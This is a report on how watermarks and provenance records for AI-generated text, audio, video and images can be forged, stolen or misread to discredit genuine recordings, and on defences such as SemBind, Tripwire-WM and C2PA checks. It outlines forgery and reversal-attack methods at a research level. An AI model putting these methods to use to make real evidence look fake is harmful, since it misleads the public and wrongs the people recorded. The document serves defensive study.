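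These watermarks can still be forged. Li and colleagues found that forgeries made with a rival method, De-Mark, passed the checker 98 to 100 percent of the time, while genuinely marked text passed only 56 to 80 percent of the time. The forgeries were less well written, and only 47 to 64 percent both passed and met a modest standard of quality. Li and colleagues' version of De-Mark also needed the marked model's probabilities for candidate words, which An and colleagues regard as ideal for an attacker. Forgeries made without the probabilities still passed 70 to 90 percent of the time in their tests.

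An and colleagues also attacked SynthID-Text, on models they had watermarked themselves. They trained a small model on the watermarked model's answers so that it learned the watermark as a pattern in its writing, then isolated and amplified that pattern. With creative writing, the detector accepted 80 to 87 percent of the forgeries at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. With book reports, it accepted 1 to 8 percent of the forgeries and 2 to 3 percent of text from unwatermarked models. The attack therefore nearly failed on book reports, although An and colleagues present it as working across different watermarks.

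The number of samples a thief needs has fallen sharply. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and a marked rewrite of it, with no knowledge of the watermark and no access to the checker. The attack rewrites a given text, and it counted as successful only if the text kept its meaning. One small model succeeded 36 to 62 percent of the time, depending on which of six watermarks it was imitating. The 62 percent was for a "distortion-free" watermark, designed to leave the model's average choice of words unchanged. None of the older methods tested on that watermark had passed 9 percent. Limiting how many answers each customer can collect would do little to stop an attack like this.

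Designers of new watermarks still tend to test them against the ETH method. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), which proposes a watermark based on meaning, does so and warns that the result is evidence "only against this count-based spoofing attack". After the re-tests by An and Li, that attack seems fairly easy to resist.

All these teams knew which models were watermarked because they had added the watermarks themselves. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a commercial model is watermarked. Desyatirikov tried to detect the watermark in Claude from its answers alone. Ten versions of a published test detected no watermark in a model that Anthropic says has one. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice, but Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive, partly because the model had refused some prompts more often than others.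 An attacker could still collect a model's answers, but would not know whether they contained a watermark to steal.

### Telling a stolen mark from a real one

A watermark thief learns which words are green after common phrases, because those phrases appear often in the stolen samples, but has to guess after rare ones. The company's own software has the key and favours green words just as consistently after both. Green words in forged text therefore tend to cluster after common phrases. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) built a test on this difference in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*. It measures how strongly the presence of green words is linked to phrase frequency, and in most settings compares the result with fresh text from the marked model, since genuine output shows some of the same pattern.

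They set the test so that it would wrongly call genuine marked text forged 1 percent of the time, and the measured rate stayed at or below that. The share of forgeries it caught depended on the length of the text:

| Length of text | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

A token is on average a little shorter than an English word, so 500 tokens is roughly a page and 3,000 a long article. A company could join several short texts to reach that length if it knew they came from one source. Only someone with the key can run the test, so a person falsely accused of using a chatbot would need the company's help. Gloaguen and colleagues tried the test on the ETH method and on forgeries by models trained on marked text. They offer no guarantee against other attacks, and suspect that a forger who kept adapting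 while learning the lists might avoid leaving the pattern.

### Voice recordings

Published forgery rates for audio and video are much harder to find than rates for text and photographs, although voice recordings and video matter most in court and in politics. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025), a study of images, notes that most research on watermark security has been about evading detection and that forgery is a newer subject.

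Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, point out that several speech watermarks come with open software, including Meta's AudioSeal and Microsoft's WavMark. Forgers don't need to steal these watermarks, because anyone can run the software on a recording of a real voice. The matching detector should then detect the watermark, since the genuine encoder added it. Müller and Debus also cite an earlier study in which attackers replaced one audio watermark with another at close to 100 percent success. That attack starts with a recording that already has a watermark, so it is more relevant to blaming the wrong company than to discrediting an unmarked phone recording.

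A classifier trained to detect AI-generated speech may accidentally learn to treat a watermark as a sign of fakery if the synthetic speech in its training data is watermarked and the human speech isn't. In their own experiments, Müller and Debus, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, trained a classifier on such data and then added the PerTh watermark to genuine recordings. The classifier classified 58 percent of them as fake, compared with 0.3 percent for an otherwise identical classifier trained on clean data.

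They repeated the test on a commercial classifier with 100 genuine English clips. It classified 4 as fake before marking, 13 with PerTh, 10 with SilentCipher, 7 with AudioSeal and none with WavMark. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size. The classifier's training data explains the PerTh result, since the vendor confirmed that it included a lot of speech with that mark. PerTh is made by Resemble AI, with which Müller is also affiliated. So a mark that one company adds to its synthetic voices can lead another company's tool to classify a real voice as fake. In the laboratory, retraining on marked and unmarked examples of both real and synthetic speech almost eliminated the effect.

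Audio checkers can also find watermarks in unmarked recordings when no forger is involved. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested AudioSeal at a threshold where it flagged 0.7 percent of a speech model's unmarked answers. At the same threshold, it flagged 4.3 percent of 1,000 untouched human recordings. After eight rounds of compression and restoration, the share flagged rose to 7 percent with Opus, a conventional audio format, and to 42 and 79 percent with two formats based on neural networks. Eight rounds is harsh treatment, and the paper proposes a competing watermark. Still, the result for untouched recordings suggests that a threshold set on synthetic speech needs a separate check on human speech before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

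### Video

*VideoMarkBench* (2025) tests removal and forgery on four video watermarks (REVMark, StegaStamp, VideoSeal and VideoShield), using real and AI-made clips. Its firmest conclusion is that all four are "broken" against both removal and forgery when the attacker has full access to the watermarking system. A company that keeps its encoder and decoder private would not ordinarily face such an attacker. According to *RobustSora* (2025), the same work also found weaknesses when the attacker had less access or none. Researchers have also copied the marks of some schemes, including VideoSeal, from one still picture to another.

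Visible marks take far less skill to forge. Some video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora 2, put a logo or a semi-transparent overlay on their videos. *RobustSora* describes attackers adding fake overlays to authentic video to trigger false positives in AI classifiers, which may have learned to detect the overlay instead of flaws in the picture. The same trick could fool people. If a genuine clip of a police shooting circulated with a generator's logo in the corner, many viewers would not think to run it through a checker.

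### How far the text results carry over

The success rates for text don't apply directly to recordings, because they depend on counting words. A text watermark is in the wording itself, so a forger has to change what the document says, if only slightly. In photographs, audio and video, the encoder adds a faint signal to the content. A forger may be able to do the same without changing the faces or voices, which would make a recording easier to discredit than a letter in that respect.

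Video may also give forgers many samples to work from. Attacks on text watermarks have used between 100 marked examples and the 640,000 on which Gloaguen and colleagues trained one of their forgers, whereas some image attacks need only one. A ten-second clip contains a few hundred frames, and if a generator puts the same signal in each, the clip might give a forger as much material as hundreds of marked pictures. This is an inference from experiments on photographs, and nobody seems to have tested it on a commercial video watermark. Compression makes forgery harder, because platforms recompress uploaded video, and forged marks on photographs faded faster than genuine ones under similar treatment. But the forger may not need to mark the whole recording, because a checker such as Google's reports a watermark even if it finds one in only part of a file.

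The statistical test for stolen text watermarks carries over least well to recordings. It detects the errors forgers make because they know the secret rule imperfectly. Gloaguen and colleagues concede that if the key leaked, forged text would be very hard to tell from text with a genuine watermark. Someone who applies an openly released audio watermark to a genuine recording is in much the same position as a forger with the key, because the watermark is real and has no imitation errors for a test to find.

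## Watermarks designed to resist forgery: what is proved and what is measured

A company that keeps its watermark's key and encoder secret has more ways to resist forgery than one that releases them. Several research teams have designed watermarks meant to fail when somebody moves them onto content the company never produced. They have proved some properties of these designs and only measured others. For photographs, they have so far measured resistance to forgery but not proved it.

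### Why an undetectable mark is not an unforgeable one

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) distinguishes several guarantees about what an attacker cannot do to a watermark. Soundness means that someone who has seen neither marked output nor a checker's answers will almost never produce something the checker accepts. This guarantee keeps the false-positive rate low, but it doesn't cover forgers, who study marked output first.

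Undetectability means that nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output. The formal version imagines a test program that requests many pictures from a generator and then guesses whether the generator marks them:

| P(program guesses "marked", if it does) − P(program guesses "marked", if it doesn't) | ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ. With a long enough key, no program that finishes in practical time does noticeably better than tossing a coin. *Reject and Report* warns that the name is easily misread, because the key's owner can still detect the mark.

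Undetectability defeats averaging attacks, but a forger can copy a mark without finding it. Attacks that work through a picture's starting noise copy all of that noise, including the mark. *Reject and Report* tests this on two undetectable watermarks, PRC (pseudorandom code) and Gaussian Shading++. With no added defence, the checkers accepted 98 to 100 percent of real photographs with a copied mark, at a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million.

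Unforgeability would rule this out. Write Φ(z, y) = 1 if two files z and y count as close. Lin and colleagues require that, for any attacker with practical computing power who can request marked outputs and consult the checker,

checker accepts z ⟹ the attacker received a marked output y with Φ(z, y) = 1

except with negligible probability. Robustness is the same arrow reversed, so that the checker accepts every file close to a marked output. A watermark with both properties accepts exactly those files that resemble something its owner marked. A real photograph of a police shooting would normally resemble nothing the forger got from an image generator, so the checker would reject it even with a copied mark. The definition offers no help to the reporter who cleaned up a clip with a company's AI tool, because the tool really did produce a marked near-copy.

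### Surviving edits without covering new content

Robustness makes forgery harder to prevent. When a checker estimates a picture's starting noise, both compression and forgery leave errors in the estimate. *SemBind* explains that these errors are hard to tell apart, so a stricter threshold rejects genuine marks damaged by compression along with forged ones. Cao and colleagues still consider a robust watermark unreliable if it lacks security, because attackers can copy it onto any content they choose.

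Digital signatures are hard to forge but don't survive editing. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one, but changing a single bit of the message makes the signature invalid. Lin and colleagues describe earlier text watermarks that hide a signature of each block of text in the next block. A forger can't sign new text, but an honest user who corrects a typo destroys the mark.

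Their solution is a "robust signature". The software computes a special hash of a block, a short summary that can be compared with another block's hash to tell whether the two blocks are similar. It signs the hash and hides both the hash and the signature in the next block. The checker extracts them, confirms that the signature is valid, and compares the signed hash with a hash of the text it is checking. To pass off very different text, a forger would have to break an ordinary digital signature or find two very different texts whose hashes wrongly indicate that they are similar. Lin and colleagues prove that neither is feasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

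In their proof, Lin and colleagues define two texts as close if few of their bits differ when compared position by position. Replacing words fits this definition, but inserting a word shifts everything after it, so the texts may no longer count as close. They acknowledge that many ways of removing a mark fall outside their guarantee.

Closeness is harder to define for pictures, since cropping a photograph changes almost every pixel position without changing what it shows. Lin and colleagues discuss an attempt by Fairoze and colleagues to sign a neural network's summary of a picture instead. The method would be unforgeable if only similar-looking pictures had similar summaries. Fairoze and colleagues then found they could easily produce pictures that looked quite different but had similar summaries, so the guarantee does not apply. Lin and colleagues believe their special hashes could solve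 this in principle, but say the versions suited to pixels may not be practical. The strongest proof therefore covers text, where forged watermarks do the least harm to recordings.

*MetaSeal* also builds a picture's watermark from a signature that depends on the picture's content. It turns the signature into a visual pattern to help it survive ordinary edits, and its checker must recover the signature exactly rather than rely on a statistical test.

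### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

SemBind ties watermarks embedded in the starting noise to the picture's subject. Its designers trained a neural network to turn any picture into a string of bits, and the company keeps that network private. Two pictures made from the same prompt get nearly the same string, while pictures from different prompts get strings that differ in about half their bits.

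To make a marked picture, the company first generates an unmarked draft from the user's prompt and computes its string. It then uses the string and a secret key to choose which numbers in the starting noise change sign, and generates the final picture from the altered noise. To check a picture, the company computes the string again from what the picture shows, reverses the corresponding sign changes and looks for the ordinary watermark. If someone has moved the mark to a picture of something else, the company reverses the wrong signs, which scrambles the mark.

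The company can choose what share σ of the noise to treat this way. Since the strings of unrelated pictures disagree on half their bits, a forged picture has about σ/2 of its signs wrong. At σ = 1, half are wrong, as they would be by chance, so no trace of the mark is left. At σ = 0.5, only a quarter are wrong, and a watermark with good error correction may still be readable.

The test results are consistent with this calculation. With σ = 1, which the designers used for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, the checkers accepted at most 10 percent of real photographs with forged marks, compared with 99 to 100 percent without SemBind. With σ = 0.5, acceptance reached 27 percent for PRC and 59 percent for Gaussian Shading++. These figures are for forgers who had the company's own image generator; with an older public one, acceptance never exceeded 13 percent.

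The designers chose the lower setting because the defence also weakens genuine watermarks. In one set of tests, the PRC checker detected the watermark in all the blurred pictures without SemBind but in only 86 percent with it. The designers prove that SemBind keeps an undetectable watermark undetectable, because random noise with some of its signs reversed is still random noise. They do not prove that it resists forgery.

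### Tripwire-WM

*Reject and Report* introduced Tripwire-WM in November 2026, a watermark designed to report forgeries as well as reject them. When SemBind rejects a forged picture, the result looks the same as for any unmarked photograph, so the company never learns that someone is copying its mark.

Each number in the starting noise has a sign and a size. PRC and Gaussian Shading++ use only the signs, so Tripwire-WM writes a description of the picture into the sizes:

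1. The company gives the picture a serial number and hides it in the signs with the ordinary watermark.
2. It generates a draft, and a secret neural network summarises what the draft shows in 128 bits.
3. It adds error correction, scrambles the result with a secret random string and writes it into the sizes.
4. It generates the final picture from this noise.

For the third step, the software either leaves a size as it is, to record a 0, or swaps it for its mirror image in the distribution, to record a 1:

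Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where F(a) is the share of sizes that are smaller than a. A size of 0.13, larger than only 10 percent of the others, becomes 1.64, larger than 90 percent of them. Small and large sizes trade places, so the overall distribution stays the same and the mark stays undetectable, which the designers prove.

Suppose a forger copies the mark from an AI picture of a lighthouse onto a photograph of a police shooting. The copied noise still contains the description of the lighthouse. The checker reads it, sees a street instead and can give one of four verdicts:

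- "Watermarked" means that the mark is present and the description fits. Only this verdict accepts the picture as the company's own.
- "Unwatermarked" means that the checker found no mark.
- "Forged" means that the mark is present but belongs to other content. The serial number also identifies the picture that supplied it.
- "Unverified" means that the mark is present but the description is unreadable, usually after heavy processing.

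"Forged" would be the best result for someone defending the photograph, because it is positive evidence that somebody tampered with the file. "Unverified" might be the worst of the three rejections, because an opponent could quote the part saying the mark is present.

### How well it worked

The designers tested two kinds of forgery, real photographs with a copied watermark and new AI pictures made from stolen noise. Only the first kind would discredit a genuine recording. They used plain photo captions from MS-COCO and more elaborate prompts from Stable-Diffusion-Prompts (SDP). They also tested SemBind and three separate anomaly detectors.

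These detectors don't change the watermark but look for signs that a picture's noise is unnatural. Two of them, G-Cos and L-SPD, come from *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* and measure how far the noise differs from what the company would have used. The third, PGID-F, refines the estimate of the noise and reports a forgery if the watermark then disappears.

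The table gives results for forgers who had the company's own image generator, across both watermarks and both prompt collections. "Accepted" means the checker wrongly treated a forgery as the company's own picture. The last column gives false alarms on the company's own pictures after blurring.

| Defence | Photographs accepted | Photographs reported as forged | New pictures accepted | New pictures reported as forged | False alarms after blurring |
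|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | – | 92–97% | – | – |
| SemBind | 9–55% | – | 17–61% | – | – |
| G-Cos | 92–98% | 2–8% | 62–76% | 20–34% | 96–98% |
| L-SPD | 98–100% | 0–2% | 66–83% | 14–29% | 0–3% |
| PGID-F | 76–98% | 2–23% | 45–78% | 19–46% | 57–83% |
| Tripwire-WM | 0% | 100% | 1–13% | 78–94% | under 1% |

On MS-COCO, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forged photographs and at most 1.8 percent of the new pictures, while SemBind accepted up to 55.0 percent and 46.2 percent respectively. On SDP, Tripwire-WM accepted up to 13.4 percent of new pictures and SemBind up to 61.4 percent. The designers say Tripwire-WM did worse on SDP because the prompts there were less like the captions they had used to train the secret network.

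The anomaly detectors missed most forgeries when the forger had the company's own generator. When the forger used an older public model, G-Cos did better and flagged 54 to 72 percent of the forged photographs, but this is of little use because it also flagged nearly every blurred picture. L-SPD raised few false alarms because it rarely flagged any picture, forged or not.

Tripwire-WM accepted 99.0 to 99.6 percent of the company's own unaltered pictures and wrongly classified 0.3 to 1.0 percent as forged. After compression, blurring and other processing, it accepted at least 85.5 percent. The designers used a calculation to set the false-positive rate for unmarked pictures at one in a million. They did not measure the rate, which would have required many millions of photographs.

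The zero for forged photographs comes from 100 photographs for each combination of watermark, prompt collection and forger's model, so a true acceptance rate of up to about 3 percent in any one combination could have produced the same result. The people who built the system also ran the tests, and some of their figures for SemBind differ widely from those SemBind's designers published. In their tests on MS-COCO, SemBind with PRC accepted 17 percent of the new pictures that forgers made with the company's own generator, and SemBind with Gaussian Shading++ accepted 46 percent. SemBind's designers had found 50 and 25 percent, respectively.

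### What the defence takes for granted

The 128-bit description distinguishes a dog from a cat, but not one dog from another. *Reject and Report* concedes that a forgery showing the same scene with a different individual would pass. Among the new pictures on SDP, the acceptance rate rose from 4 percent when the forger's prompt was least like the original to between 24 and 27 percent when the two were most alike. The tests on photographs did not single out similar scenes. A mark copied from an AI picture of a street arrest, a subject people argue about, might therefore pass on a real photograph of another street arrest.

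The defence also depends on keeping the neural network secret. The network builds on three publicly available image models, and the designers tested what happens when a forger guesses which ones. The checker accepted at most 9.2 percent of the forged new pictures when the forger guessed one model correctly, up to 60.2 percent when the forger guessed all three, and up to 82.6 percent when the forger had the network itself. An additional check stopped all of these forgeries, but the designers call it a heuristic and note that attackers have defeated similar checks.

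They also assume that the forger cannot submit pictures to the checker, because its verdicts would gradually reveal how the network judges pictures. Unlike the watermark's key, this secret has no mathematical guarantee. The only proofs concern undetectability and the chance of misreading a stored description, which is below one in two million.

A forger can also try to make the stored description unreadable, so that the checker reports "unverified" instead of "forged". The designers added a test that catches most such attempts, though in the worst case the checker still reported 13.6 percent as "unverified". These forgeries passed as the company's own no more often than ordinary forgeries did.

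SemBind and Tripwire-WM both require the company to generate every picture twice, which doubled the time per picture from 3 to 6 seconds on the designers' hardware. Both also need a generator that starts from noise the company controls, so neither could simply be added to SynthID, which marks finished pictures.

### What Google has published about SynthID

Gowal and colleagues tie the mark to its picture in a different way. SynthID's encoder adapts the mark to the content, and during training they penalised marks that still worked after being transferred to another picture. They want the mark to be a "specific signature of the content itself". Souček and colleagues showed that an adaptive encoder isn't enough to achieve this, since Video Seal has one and its decoder still accepted transferred marks. The training penalty addresses that weakness directly, but how well it works has to be measured.

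Gowal and colleagues' main experiments cover visual quality, detection after everyday edits and recovery of the hidden message, but do not measure resistance to forgery. They report testing SynthID internally against attacks stronger than those they expected in practice, but give no success rate for forgery. SynthID-O's high detection rate shows that genuine watermarks survive, but it does not show whether the detector would accept a forged one.

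Gowal and colleagues also allow the checker to abstain when a file seems to match several of the hidden messages that SynthID's mark can carry. They find that the number of matches is often a good sign of tampering. They also suggest leaving some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones, which are hard to mark well.

A weakness in the encoder would be hard to repair. Google can update its decoder at any time, but the decoder has to keep recognising every mark Google has released. If forgers learned to copy an early version of the mark, Google would have to find a way to reject the copies or stop recognising its own older pictures.

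### Requiring a fingerprint match or a signed record

A company can also guard against forgery by checking more than the watermark. Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring a picture both to contain the right hidden message and to match the stored fingerprint (a numerical summary) of a picture the company generated. A real photograph with a copied watermark should have no match, because the company never generated it.

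If the two checks fail independently,

P(forged photograph reported as AI) = P(copied mark passes) × P(false fingerprint match)

With invented figures of 95 percent for the first and 1 percent for the second, the checker would wrongly report slightly under 1 percent of forged photographs. Nearly all the protection comes from the fingerprint. Fairoze and colleagues produced different pictures with matching summaries, which suggests that a forger who knows how the company computes its fingerprints may be able to fool that check too.

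The company would also have to decide what to report when it finds a watermark but no matching fingerprint, since it may have deleted old fingerprints. Gowal and colleagues write that they explored combining the two methods, but they don't say that Google's public checker requires both. Young and colleagues are more sceptical. They don't consider fingerprints a way to get high-confidence results and would keep them for manual investigation of high-risk cases.

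Young and colleagues prefer to link the watermark to signed provenance. An AI tool would create a signed record of the picture it made, attach it to the file, keep a copy, and hide the record's identifying number in the picture. If a platform stripped the attached record, a checker could read the number and retrieve the copy. Young and colleagues count this and checking an attached record directly as the two most trustworthy ways to validate a file, and they exclude watermarks with no signed record behind them.

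A forger who copied such a mark onto a real photograph would also copy its number, which would lead to the record of a different picture. The checker or its user would still have to detect the mismatch. Young and colleagues recommend showing people where edits occurred and, where possible, thumbnails of the material that went into a file, which would make a mismatch easier to spot. If the photograph still had a signed record from the camera, that record would contradict the one linked to the watermark, and the checker should report both the watermark and the camera's record.

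### Who should be able to use the checker

Researchers disagree about how widely to open these checkers. Cao and colleagues define security as ensuring that only authorised parties can add or verify a watermark, so under their definition a public checker is a breach. *Reject and Report* also restricts access, with a trusted service that holds the secrets and checks pictures for platforms, fact-checkers and regulators. If the service opened to the public, it would have to limit queries. But a forger with an account at an approved organisation could still use the checker, so restricting access reduces the risk without removing it.

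The argument for openness is that a mark nobody can check does little to inform the public. A photographer whose picture someone has called fake would also have to rely on the company's willingness to investigate. As a compromise, Young and colleagues propose showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators the weaker signals as well.

Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID's defences for attackers who see only a checker's answers, and they mention query limits as further protection. Google has now opened its checker to everyone, so outsiders can test those precautions. Tripwire-WM's designers assume that outsiders can't run this kind of test.

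Cryptographic signatures could in theory settle the disagreement. Lin and colleagues prove that their text watermark stays unforgeable even when everyone has the key for checking it, because adding the watermark requires a different key. Gowal and colleagues name public checking through such signatures as a goal for future work on SynthID.

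## Signed provenance, edit labels and reversal attacks

The public can already check C2PA records safely, which watermark designers are still working to make possible for watermarks. C2PA signatures are also far harder to forge than watermarks are to copy. A genuine recording can still be discredited, because a valid signature guarantees less than many people assume and a platform can turn an accurate record into a misleading label.

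### How a record is made and checked

Suppose the bystander's phone supports the standard. C2PA, the coalition that maintains it, describes the process in a public explainer:

1. The phone's software writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. They can cover when and with what device it was made, any edits, and whether AI performed them.
2. The software computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content at all.
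3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. It usually embeds the signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest, in the file.

A checker then needs three things to be true:

record is valid = signature is correct AND signer is on the trust list AND H(file) = h

Here h is the hash stored in the record, and H(file) is the hash that the checker computes from its copy of the file. The trust list contains the authorities that C2PA has approved to issue signing certificates. The signer is normally a device or program, and the core standard doesn't cover people's identities, partly to protect their privacy.

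A valid result shows who signed the statements and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true. The history may also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history won't mention the crop, and whoever next signs the file implicitly vouches for the cropped picture.

A failed check is weak evidence of fakery, because recompressing a file changes its hash even when the picture looks the same.

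The reliability of a signed statement depends on where it was signed. Young and colleagues have most confidence in records signed in a well-run data centre. The owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the statements. Phones are better protected because they can detect some kinds of tampering and report whether the signing software has been modified. Young and colleagues expect signing on ordinary devices to produce some false records, including "non-AI content that is marked as synthetic". Newer versions of the standard grade certificates by the security of the device, but in January 2026 there was no guidance on how to show those grades to the public.

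### An accurate record and a misleading label

The central case that Young and colleagues work through involves no forgery. Suppose the bystander had also taken a photograph of the shooting. Someone who wants people to dismiss the photograph uses an AI tool to erase a piece of litter from the pavement, then reposts the picture. The tool adds its watermark and signs a record that correctly lists an AI edit to one small area. A platform then labels the picture "AI-generated".

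The photograph still shows what happened. The watermark is real, since the tool did process the picture, and the record is accurate, with a valid signature and a matching hash. Stronger cryptography would not correct the error, which is in the display. It shows "AI made this picture" when an AI tool changed only part of it.

Young and colleagues compare two ways of displaying such a picture. A poor checker reads only the watermark and reports that the picture is synthetic, AI-generated or modified. A better one also reads the record, shows a thumbnail of the picture before the edit and marks the area that changed. Viewers can then see that the edit removed the litter and did not alter the officer or the gun.

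A social media feed has little room for such detail, so they recommend that platforms let users download the full record. They also want C2PA to develop display standards based on research. They prefer to show the public only high-confidence results, which would exclude 40 of the 60 combinations of results they considered for a file with a record, a watermark and a fingerprint.

The thumbnail has limits as a defence. C2PA calls a file that goes into an edit an "ingredient". The finished file doesn't usually contain the ingredient's full data, so a later viewer can't check the ingredient's hash. The editing tool checks it when importing the file and records the result, which the viewer has to trust. If the bystander's original had no provenance record, the thumbnail would show only what somebody gave the tool. It could persuade viewers that the AI edit was trivial, but it couldn't show that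 the picture came from a camera.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so Young and colleagues have an interest in concluding that the display is at fault and not the signature. But a case from 2024 supports their conclusion.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" when it detected standard AI indicators in an image or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own account, says that content with only minor AI edits also got the label, which surprised many creators. Silicon Republic also reported that the label was appearing on real content touched up with digital tools.

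The edits were often of the kind that Young and colleagues describe. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, mentions people who had used an AI tool to extend a background. The problem involved no attacker. She attributes it partly to Meta's adoption of C2PA, which she otherwise praises, because the standard gave Meta's systems technical signals they could turn into labels.

Meta responded by renaming the label "AI info", to cover content that people had made or edited with AI. The new wording no longer made a false claim about a retouched photograph, but few users selected the label to find out more. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed the label more than 380 billion times on over 360 million items. Users clicked on it or otherwise interacted with it about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 displays. Instagram's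 ratio was similar. Meta counts a display whenever the label loads, so many people may not have noticed it, and the figures don't show how many of the items were real photographs. They suggest that very few of the people who see the label will read an explanation they have to click to open.

Meta also suggested that it would take the amount of AI editing into account. Leibowicz doubts this is the right measure. Her example is a fake video of President Biden cursing his opponents, in which a single AI-generated word would have been enough to mislead. Extending a background may change far more of a picture without affecting its meaning. If labels show where the edit is, as Young and colleagues propose, nobody has to pick a threshold, but viewers must judge for themselves whether the edit matters.

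In its submission, which appears in Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google also warns that a plain "AI or not" label can make it harder for users to judge what to trust. According to Leibowicz, some industry participants at a March 2024 workshop said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and led people to distrust accurate content. They had not published those tests, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the results.

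A label can also affect how many people see a recording. Partnership on AI (2025) advises platforms to train moderators, and the automated systems that moderate and rank posts, to consider several signals of trust rather than AI labels alone. Otherwise, a wrongly labelled recording might lose its audience before anyone could dispute the label.

Meta has since promised to follow the European Union's voluntary code on marking AI content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) announced the decision and warned against "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" that overwhelms people. Meta would benefit from fewer rules, but labelling does vary between platforms. In the examples that Young and colleagues collected in February 2026, LinkedIn showed an AI-made picture's credentials automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube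 displayed a label after the person posting had chosen to add one, so the reliability of those labels depended on that person.

### Other reversal attacks

Young and colleagues also consider records that are false from the start. Someone could sign a new record for a genuine photograph, stating that AI made it. The signature would be valid because it proves only that the signer made the statement. The photographer's best answer would be an earlier signed record of the same picture. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could one day keep such records in a shared store, where a checker could find the original and its date.

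An attacker might be able to discredit a real photograph without altering the file. They can use an AI tool to produce a close imitation, which a checker will correctly identify as synthetic, and then present that result as though it applied to the original. Young and colleagues conclude that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake. That seems too strong, because if the file showed a shooting, for example, a second witness's video of it would also be hard to explain away, even without a signature.

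Unsigned metadata creates a simpler problem. If someone changes the date stored in a genuine photograph, a picture of today's event can look like an old one. The checker that Young and colleagues recommend would ignore the unsigned date, but a checker that displays unsigned metadata would show the false date.

A reversal attack can also make an AI-made picture look genuine. An attacker could remove the picture's marks and sign it with a stolen certificate as a camera photograph. The main protection proposed is an up-to-date trust list, which works only if somebody notices and reports the theft.

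### When the record and the watermark disagree

A checker that reads both the record and the watermark needs a rule for handling conflicts between them. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied pictures whose valid record describes ordinary human editing but whose watermark indicates that AI made them. The standard makes this possible because it doesn't require signers to disclose that a file began as AI output. The researchers knew of no system in use that compared the two signals.

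Their proposed check sorts files into four states, one of which has two versions:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid record | Silent Zone | Fragile Provenance |
| Valid record | Authenticated Content | Verified Synthetic, if the record discloses AI generation; Authenticated Fake, if it doesn't |

The researchers generated 500 pictures and made seven versions of each, for a total of 3,500 test images. One version had neither a watermark nor a record, one had only a watermark, and one had a watermark with an honest record. The other four had a watermark and a misleading record, and in three of those they first compressed the picture, cropped it or put it through a simulated screenshot. The check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

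They also submitted one picture to the public Content Credentials Verify site. With the honest record attached, the site identified the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading record, it showed a human edit and didn't mention AI. The researchers had made the signing certificate themselves, and the site's only warning in either case was that it didn't recognise the issuer.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the check combines two yes-or-no results and succeeds whenever both are right. The chosen watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, also survived every alteration. Even the worst-affected picture kept 90 percent of its hidden bits, and the check required only 75 percent. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker watermark might disappear and leave the misleading record unchallenged.

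More importantly, every picture in the test was AI-generated. The researchers wanted to catch fakes that look authentic, so they assumed that an AI watermark is truthful and that a record which conflicts with it is misleading. That assumption is wrong for a genuine photograph with a forged watermark. Adding the watermark changes the pixels, so the camera's record would no longer match. The photograph would then count as "Fragile Provenance", which the researchers treat as evidence of synthetic origin. If an editing program later signed the marked copy without mentioning AI, it would count as an "Authenticated Fake" under the same rules.

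A real photograph with a trivial AI edit doesn't fit the table either. If its record lists an edit but not AI generation, a strict reading of the rules would also make it an "Authenticated Fake". An untouched camera photograph would fit "Authenticated Content", the only state that Nemecek and colleagues did not test. Their false-alarm rate of zero therefore doesn't apply to genuine recordings.

Comparing the signals is still useful if the checker reports when they conflict. A newsroom that saw "This file has a record of human editing and an AI watermark" would know to ask for the original, but it would be less likely to ask if it saw only the word "fake".

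### Nikon's revoked certificates

A camera can also put a valid signature on a picture it didn't take. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard, a feature it presented as protection against falsified and manipulated images. About a week later a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the Z6III would sign somebody else's image. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, he didn't have to break the cryptography.

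Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Later that month Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. In the email, which Nikon Rumors reprinted in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, Nikon wrote that the credentials on photographers' pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

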